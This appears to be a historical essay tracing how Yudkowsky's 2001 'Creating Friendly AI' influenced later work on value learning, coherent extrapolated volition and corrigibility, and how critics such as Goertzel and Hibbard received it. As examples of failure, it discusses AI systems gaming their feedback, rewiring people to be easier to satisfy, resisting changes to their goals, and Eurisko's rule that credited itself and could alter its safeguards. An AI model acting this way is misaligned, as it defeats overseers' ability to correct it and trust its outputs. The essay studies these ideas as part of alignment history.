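Yudkowsky was willing to accept more than one possible answer. The AI had to agree with people at least where they agree with one another; he guessed, for example, that 95% of people would object to exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It also had to be at least as safe as handing power to a human mind that had improved itself to superintelligence. Any remaining differences between possible Friendly AIs had to matter far less to each person than what everyone stood to gain.

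The argument is weakest where it moves from shared reasons to shared conclusions. People may appeal to fairness because listeners expect it, and still disagree about what is fair once they know the facts. The laser analogy has a similar weakness. Selfishness may cancel out, but a bias that most people share, such as indifference to animals, would add up just as altruism does.

### Bostrom in 2003 and Yudkowsky in 2004

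The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up part of the 2001 design within two years. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote of a superintelligence that "Its top goal should be friendliness" and cited *Creating Friendly AI* in a footnote to that sentence. He also used Yudkowsky's word "supergoal". This is direct evidence that he knew the document and thought it the right reference for that goal.

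Bostrom did not adopt the design in "Creating Friendly AI", however. He argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, because dropping a goal is a poor way to achieve it, so he recommended giving the machine an explicit top goal. In 2001, Yudkowsky had worried that this stability would protect a mistaken goal just as well. Bostrom also saw this danger, and gave the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists any attempt to change that goal.

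Bostrom's paper also describes a way to avoid spelling out the goal. If people are unsure how to value some outcome, they could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have judged it after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. This proposal appeared a year before Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which rests on much the same idea. Probably neither man invented it, since philosophers had long defined what is right by what an ideally informed and impartial judge would approve of. Roderick Firth published a well-known version in 1952. Yudkowsky said he began thinking along these lines when he read Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*.

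*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* introduces the idea with the example of a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. So far this corrects a factual error, as in the mime case.

In a harder example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. An AI that extrapolated Fred's volition would leave out the murder. The AI would be correcting a motive that Fred himself rejects, which learning more about Steve could not have corrected.

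The 2004 proposal kept the 2001 design's central commitment that the programmers have no special moral authority. The AI should therefore refer the choice of values back to humanity and be able to replace its own procedure if people would want that. The proposal also reused the laser analogy to describe how the love that Gandhi and Martin Luther King felt for everyone adds up, while the hatreds of hostile groups cancel out.

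Much of the machinery changed, though:

| | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI starts | The programmers' own philosophy, from which it removes whatever is personal to them | The volitions of everyone alive |
| How it settles disagreement | A majority vote on basic fairness | The strength and clarity of wishes also count, so a firm 10% might outweigh a muddled 60% |
| Rule for individuals | Respect for each person's volition, as an interim definition of Friendliness | Individual volition rejected as a starting point |
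| If people don't converge | A "sufficiently" convergent answer will do | The attempt fails visibly and safely |

Yudkowsky already had doubts about the voting rules when he published them. His reason for rejecting individual volition was more stable. He argued that a collective process could decide to give each person a separate sphere, but people in a system of separate spheres would have no way to vote to end it, so any mistake in the rules between spheres would be permanent.

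Yudkowsky pointed out that a selfish majority might then vote to disenfranchise a decent minority, and called this "a real possibility". A reader named Christian Rovner found that troubling, but Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, saying that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome but could only approve or reject it. If people don't converge, somebody has to choose between trusting the majority and trusting the programmers, a difficulty that *Creating Friendly AI* had mostly avoided by expecting convergence.

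The 2004 proposal almost certainly descends from the 2001 document. Yudkowsky wrote that he could still see the foundations of extrapolated volition in the earlier work, although his younger self had not got the theory right, "not even close", and had made up "silly names" for standard ideas.

### Value loading and indirect normativity

A decade later, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) presented these questions in the form in which most later readers encountered them, and dealt with them in separate chapters. Chapter 12 covers the value-loading problem, which is how to get any intended values into an AI as its final goals. Bostrom points out that programmers can't list every possible world and give each a value, because there are far too many. He compares several alternatives, including evolution, reinforcement learning (training by reward), a temporary goal system that the programmers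 later replace, and value learning.

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked which values programmers should load into an AI if they could load any. His answer was indirect normativity. Because people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest, they should specify a process for finding out and leave much of the reasoning to the superintelligence. He discussed coherent extrapolated volition at the greatest length, along with alternatives such as telling the AI to do what is morally right or to do what its makers mean. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014), he still listed coherent extrapolated volition as a candidate for the best solution, but said it might be very difficult to implement.

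Chapter 12 has a closer link to the 2001 design. Its section on value learning includes a box titled "An AI that wants to be friendly". According to *Superintelligence 21*, a summary written for an online reading group in early 2015, the box presents a proposal by Yudkowsky in which the AI aims at some property F. The AI doesn't know what F is, but it assumes people's words are about F and learns from them. Yudkowsky had worked out this idea, called external reference semantics, at length in *Creating Friendly AI*.

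This is the best evidence that a specific idea from the 2001 design, and not just its name or general aim, reached a wide readership. Bostrom credited the idea to Yudkowsky and had known the document since at least 2003. The book also came out of years of contact with Yudkowsky's circle. Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky for extensive discussions and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, for detailed comments, and wrote that the influences on the book were "too many to fully document". He may therefore have learned about parts of the proposal through conversation.

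Yudkowsky soon borrowed a term from Bostrom in turn. When the website Edge asked contributors in 2015 what they thought about machines that think, Yudkowsky (2015) titled his reply *The Value Loading Problem*.

### Value learning as mathematics

Reinforcement learning and value learning can look alike because a person gives feedback in both. *Superintelligence 21* explains the difference with an owner who keeps telling an AI that its actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word, like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 warning that ends up pursuing typed approval. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable.

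A commenter on the summary doubted that the distinction would hold in practice, because the machine has only its training data, and "do what makes the owner say 'friendly'" fits that data perfectly, even if the AI gets the result by torture. The reply was that this depends on what the AI believes causes what. If it believes that people call actions friendly because the actions are friendly, forcing someone to say the word achieves nothing. Both points seem right, so somebody has to give the AI that belief about causes, because feedback alone won't.

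The usual formal statement of value learning comes from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey replaced the reinforcement learner's total reward with an average over many candidate utility functions, weighted by how likely each is to be the right one:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × [sum over candidates U of P(U, given the outcome) × U(outcome)]

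Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out an old coat. It estimates a 70% chance that the owner would be glad, worth 10, and a 30% chance that the owner treasures the coat, worth −40. Throwing it out has an expected value of 7 − 12 = −5, so the robot leaves the coat alone. If it can ask first, and asking lowers the value by 1, the expected value of asking is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so it asks.

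The formula makes precise what Yudkowsky had described informally as probabilistic supergoals. It doesn't specify which candidates to include or what should count as evidence for them, and another commenter on the summary asked why anyone should expect the list to contain an adequate candidate. With shapers, Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing part by having the AI look for the causes of people's judgments, but he never turned them into mathematics. In early 2015 the reading group recommended Dewey's paper as the main work on value learning in AI safety, and did not mention *Creating Friendly AI*.

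In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Soares, at MIRI, explained why programmers can't just write down an AI's goal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested building an AI that acts to produce happy human faces and voices. Soares replied that such an AI would mass-produce cheap animatronics, because its goal doesn't specify the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling. Yudkowsky had made almost the same complaint in 2004, using the example of a solar system full of tiny smiley faces. Soares also quoted a more general version from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system that optimises for some variables will often push others, including ones that people care about, to extreme values.

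Learning from labelled examples has its own problems. Soares imagined programmers teaching an AI to make diamond by labelling carbon atoms in its model of the world. If the AI then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, its new model may contain no "carbon atoms", and it may no longer know what its goal refers to. The examples may also leave out something too obvious to mention, such as that happy people should have brains. Soares wanted the AI to notice such gaps and ask about them, but it might spend its first week asking about irrelevant details such as wind patterns. An AI with a good model of its operators could guess which questions matter to them.

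That last suggestion is close to shaper/anchor semantics, because the AI looks past people's statements to the minds that produced them. But Soares cited a 2011 work by Yudkowsky for the complexity and fragility of human values, and Bostrom's book for much of the rest. The 2001 document's influence reached Soares through at least one later text and through the institute itself.

### A separate line through Berkeley

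Russell's work on learning values has a different history. In 2000, a year before *Creating Friendly AI*, he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. For example, a program that watches a skilled driver could work out how the driver weighs speed against safety. Control engineers had studied a version of the inverse problem since the 1960s.

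In 2016 Russell and colleagues at Berkeley turned this into cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. A human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The human therefore has a reason to teach as well as act, and the robot has a reason to learn from the human. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) summarised the approach in three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

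The second principle closely resembles the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*, but the method behind it, inverse reinforcement learning, predates that document. Russell's 2016 paper drew the method from his 2000 paper, independently of MIRI. The two approaches also use evidence differently, since inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences that explain what people do, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine why people hold their moral views and to discard the bad reasons.

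Yudkowsky more plausibly influenced Russell's motives. Russell's textbook discussed Friendly AI in 2009, citing Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and Bostrom thanked both Russell and Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*. This contact may have helped persuade Russell that superintelligence was a reason to work on learning human preferences, but it doesn't account for the technique.

### Values in language models

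Large language models gain detailed knowledge of human moral judgment from text before anyone trains them to act on it, so in 2025 and 2026 people have argued less about how an AI could learn what humans value and more about whether it will care. Some critics count this against Bostrom, because AIs came to understand instructions long before becoming superintelligent. His defenders answer that he always allowed for an AI that understands what its makers meant and does something else. In 2001, Yudkowsky similarly distinguished learning what Friendliness is from wanting to learn it.

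Developers now also try to teach models the reasons for their values. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models explains much of the reasoning behind the conduct it prescribes, so that a model can handle cases it doesn't cover. Yudkowsky wanted to teach reasons along with conclusions for the same purpose. Most parents and teachers do this too, so the resemblance is not evidence that Anthropic got the idea from him.

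## Citations, recollections and historians' judgments of the document

Citations and recollections are more direct evidence of influence than similarities between ideas, because they record what people say they read. They show that *Creating Friendly AI* had few readers, many of them close to Yudkowsky, and that few of them took up his proposals for an AI that could correct its own goals.

### What later writers cited it for

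Scholars mostly cited the document as a source for the term "Friendly AI" or for the difficulty of the problem. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites it for the remark that the proposal to give an AI human goals before it becomes too powerful to control "faces many difficulties". Muehlhauser and Helm both worked at Yudkowsky's institute.

Muehlhauser and Helm then made their own case that human values are complex and hard to specify. They asked readers to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles it is given, literally and throughout the universe. An equally powerful and literal AI told to minimise human suffering would find a painless way to kill everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. As a remedy, they pointed to proposals such as coherent extrapolated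 volition and did not use the 2001 design.

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cited the document for the term "Friendly AI" in another chapter of the same book. In a passage that Bill Hibbard quotes in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, they described a Friendly AI as one with "a stable, desirable utility function". Yudkowsky had proposed something slightly different in 2001, an AI that could revise its supergoals.

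Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also credited the document with introducing the term "Friendly AI", and complained that nobody had said precisely what it meant. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of problems people can.) The complaint is fair, since Yudkowsky defined the term by referring to actions that benefit humans without specifying what counts as a benefit. Goertzel's own version was an AI that promotes joy and growth and respects people's freedom to choose.

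One citing author, Waser (2014), did discuss the design. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Waser credited Yudkowsky with the plan of "rigorously designing a benevolent goal architecture", a phrase close to the document's subtitle. Waser also quoted Yudkowsky's view that sealing off an AI's goal system won't work in the long term, and disagreed with it.

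Waser's main example was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program from the early 1980s that invented and rated its own rules. One rule quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could alter any of the program's code, including safeguards, so Lenat had to stop them from changing a small part of it. Waser concluded that a safe AI needs moral emotions, such as guilt and shame, that it can't edit.

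Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI with Friendliness as its only supergoal would not want to cheat. Waser objected that the supergoal might contradict itself, or that an accident or an attacker might replace it. Yudkowsky had the same reasonable worries and designed external reference semantics and causal validity semantics partly to deal with them, but Waser mentioned neither design.

### Why a citation count would mislead

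Counting these citations would give them all equal weight, although most show only that the writer knew where the term came from. It would also miss much of the discussion, because Yudkowsky published the document on the institute's website and many of his critics replied on mailing lists. Writers who cited it gave at least three different web addresses, so an index could easily miss some citations or split them among several entries.

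In *Two draft papers*, a June 2006 message to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) also asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to a draft chapter he called "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". The chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* two years later. Anyone who complied would have cited it even for ideas they had first met in the 2001 document. A low citation count would therefore be poor evidence that few people had read *Creating Friendly AI*, just as the missing citation in MIRI's 2015 corrigibility paper is poor evidence about what its authors had read.

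### Early praise and early objections

Version 1.0 opens with the two endorsements. Drexler, who chaired the Foresight Institute, wrote that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". He praised the institute for taking up the subject without committing himself to the design. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called the document "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

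Less than a year later, Goertzel (2002) still praised the breadth and depth of Yudkowsky's thinking but thought the design very unlikely to work. He based his objection on his own theory of mind, in which abstract concepts sit above concrete ones and largely control them. He saw being good to humans as a special case of valuing life, which is more abstract, but Yudkowsky had put it at the top and treated more general aims, such as creating new ideas, as ways of serving it. Goertzel expected that an AI that kept rewriting itself would soon rearrange its values into the more natural order, with kindness to humans no longer at the top.

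He preferred to build in abstract values, such as creating new patterns and preserving useful old ones, and to teach the AI about life and happiness later. His AI system, Novamente, had a component, the PleasureNode, that registered pleasure when the system met its built-in goals. Human teachers would also be able to trigger it when the system was near happy people.

Goertzel admitted that his theory was a hypothesis and that nobody could calculate how likely an AI's goals were to drift. He thought drift was extremely likely under Yudkowsky's design, and supposed that Yudkowsky thought it fairly unlikely. Goertzel's alternative also has a problem, because an AI that cares most about new patterns has no particular reason to keep people around. He gave the values about life and happiness only "a prayer of survival".

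Goertzel's summary of the design focuses on the supergoal of Friendliness and how to teach it. Like Bostrom in 2003, he left out Yudkowsky's idea that the AI should treat the supergoal as uncertain. He remained unconvinced of the institute's broader claim that building advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably end in disaster. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and still hadn't seen a clear argument for that claim.

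Hibbard, the computer scientist who had proposed an AI that learns to produce happy faces and voices, examined the self-correcting parts more closely. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) covers both the document and a shorter list of recommendations based on it. Under those recommendations, designers should let an AI revise its supergoals when it finds them "mistaken". The recommendations also use words such as "valid" and "good", but include no rigorous standard for any of these terms. Hibbard feared that a wealthy organisation would define them to suit itself.

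He had a similar objection to the final definition of Friendliness, which depended on what all humans have in common. Only a superintelligence could work that out, so until the AI became one, its values would be whatever its programmers chose.

Yudkowsky replied within a day that "CFAI [Creating Friendly AI] is confessedly incomplete." He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI can perform. He agreed it was alarming that he didn't have one. He also thought a young AI shouldn't act in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said.

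Hibbard found the main gap in the design. An AI needs some test of what counts as a mistake before it can look for mistakes in its goals, and *Creating Friendly AI* describes such a test mostly through examples.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed more sharply about politics. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable", and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. Hibbard answered that corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and instill their own values in them, such as profit and military power. He wanted a public movement to press for regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

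Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing to fight over, because anyone who knew how to give an AI any values they chose could give it values that represented all of humanity. He argued that someone without that knowledge would fail to get what they asked for and might destroy the world by accident. He also saw no chance of forcing a developer who opposed Friendly AI to build it.

This assumes that anyone clever enough to control an AI's values would also choose to be fair, which Hibbard had good reason to doubt. MIRI has since moved closer to Hibbard's position. In 2023 it began to put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming to get major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This is only a partial reversal, because a halt doesn't require officials to judge whether an AI's values are safe, which Yudkowsky had thought they couldn't do.

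Hibbard's last objection was that the document relied on Bayesian reasoning, in which an AI updates probabilities based on evidence. He thought intelligence also required learning from sensory experience and rewards. Yudkowsky answered that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning, and compared any other reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky may have been right about ideal reasoning, but Hibbard had the better idea of how people would build AI, since developers now train models on large amounts of data and often use rewards.

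Later that month, Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard's own proposal with an early version of his objection about tiny smiley faces. He added that an AI built on that proposal would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people.

Hibbard later conceded some points. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) judged the institute's newer theory an improvement because it no longer depended on the undefined words, but criticized it for still neglecting politics. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) acknowledged that his own idea was flawed because an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

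Yudkowsky had described nearly the same failure in 2001, in the dialogue where the second AI offers to rewire its programmer's brain. But Hibbard credited the point to a 2005 book by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and to Dewey's 2011 paper on value learning, and he still rejected the argument about tiny smiling faces. Although Hibbard had studied the document closely, his later agreement with it on this point is weak evidence that it influenced him.

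### Yudkowsky's own verdict

Yudkowsky soon lost confidence in his early work. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising that he had spent six years avoiding any real change to his plans, and that he had to say "I don't know how to do this yet." This realisation seems to have come in late 2002, so the six years include the writing of *Creating Friendly AI*.

Yudkowsky was blunter in a comment under one of his blog posts from February 2009. "CFAI is obsolete," he wrote, adding that nothing in it was his current view unless he explicitly said so. He thought it had been replaced by coherent extrapolated volition, his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and any good AI textbook, such as Russell and Norvig's. On another occasion, he told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

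Although Yudkowsky rejected his own solution, he still took the problem seriously. The February 2009 post calls Friendly AI "a major unsolved research problem". If anything, he had come to think it was harder. In 2001 he expected making an AI Friendly to take programmers little effort compared with building the AI. By 2008 he no longer saw these as separate tasks.

He explained this in the discussion under his 2008 essay, in reply to Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important and finish after somebody else had built a powerful AI. Yudkowsky answered that research on Friendly AI was AI research, but with the unstable designs ruled out. Doing the right thing, he wrote, "is not a module, it is the AI". Legg pointed out that this left a small group attempting a harder version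 of the problem with fewer methods than its rivals. Yudkowsky answered that kind of argument by saying that a deadline doesn't make an unsafe design any safer. Both points can be true, and together they give strong reason to doubt that the institute could succeed by itself.

One part of the document isn't entirely "obsolete", because the works that Yudkowsky listed as replacements don't supply a working design for an AI that lets people correct its goals. Those works explain what an AI should aim for, how its mind might differ from a human one, and how an agent chooses between actions. MIRI returned to the design problem in its 2015 paper but didn't solve it.

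In 2001, Yudkowsky allowed that his whole approach might be wrong. He imagined a later researcher writing *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and "an utterly different underlying philosophy", and said that a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself to match. He later replaced much of the philosophy but never produced another design as complete.

### Readers who came to it later

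Some readers agreed with Yudkowsky's verdict. In January 2010 a LessWrong commenter who had read the document once, about a year and a half earlier, wrote that the opening chapters on the challenges of Friendly AI and on anthropomorphism still seemed relevant, though later blog posts had mostly replaced them. The commenter described the chapter on goal systems as a homemade version of expected utility theory and the design as mostly "premature nontechnical speculation", although it might have been a useful step towards something more rigorous. The commenter also thought the policy chapter was mostly wrong.

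The commenter was relying on memory, but the verdict on the design matches Hibbard's criticism and Yudkowsky's own concession in 2003.

Other readers valued the document more. Around 2011 someone on LessWrong asked whether it was still worth reading after ten years. One person replied that it had inspired them to work towards Friendly AI, and doubted that Yudkowsky's later writing would have affected them as strongly. Another had found it a year or two earlier and had come to LessWrong through it. A third reported that a few people at the Singularity Institute thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else.

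One reader who came to LessWrong through "Creating Friendly AI" singled out its chapter on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to nonhuman things. Yudkowsky argued there that people expect an AI to resent its makers because a human servant might. He wrote that evolution gave humans the machinery for resentment and revenge, and that an AI wouldn't have it unless somebody put it there. A young AI that was attacked might never think of hitting back. It might still try to prevent further damage, but only because damage would interfere with its goals.

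The argument helped move discussion of dangerous AI away from robot rebellions and towards badly chosen goals. Muehlhauser and Helm made a related point in 2012. They avoided the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with virtues such as honesty and modesty, and instead used "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever those are. They didn't cite the 2001 document for this, and by then Yudkowsky had repeated the argument in several places.

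The recollections from 2011 are good evidence that the document brought at least a couple of people into Yudkowsky's circle, some of them after he had tried to direct its readers elsewhere. They can't show how common this was, because people who found the document dull had little reason to join the discussion. They also don't show that any of these readers went on to do alignment research.

### Judgments of its place in history

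No independent historian appears to have examined *Creating Friendly AI* in detail. Most people who have judged it argued with Yudkowsky on mailing lists, worked with him, or found the subject through his writing. Later accounts of the period tend to focus on the institute's strategy, and readers have to infer the document's importance from them.

In January 2024, MIRI wrote that it had turned to the alignment problem around 2003. Before that, it said, it had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By this account, *Creating Friendly AI* came about two years before the institute made alignment its focus.

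That is hard to reconcile with the document, or with Yudkowsky's admission in November 2000 that he had been careless about the problem. The later date more plausibly marks when he stopped thinking he was nearly ready to build a seed AI. The 2001 document belongs to both periods because he treated alignment there as a serious technical problem but still expected to solve it soon.

In 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, reopened the question of whether the institute should ever have planned to build a Friendly AI itself. Dai had opposed the plan since 2004, and argued that a small team would face safety problems it couldn't even recognise. Dai had also asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. In 2001 Yudkowsky would have answered that the AI should catch them. After he gave up on that design, the institute had no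 comparable safeguard against errors in its own philosophy.
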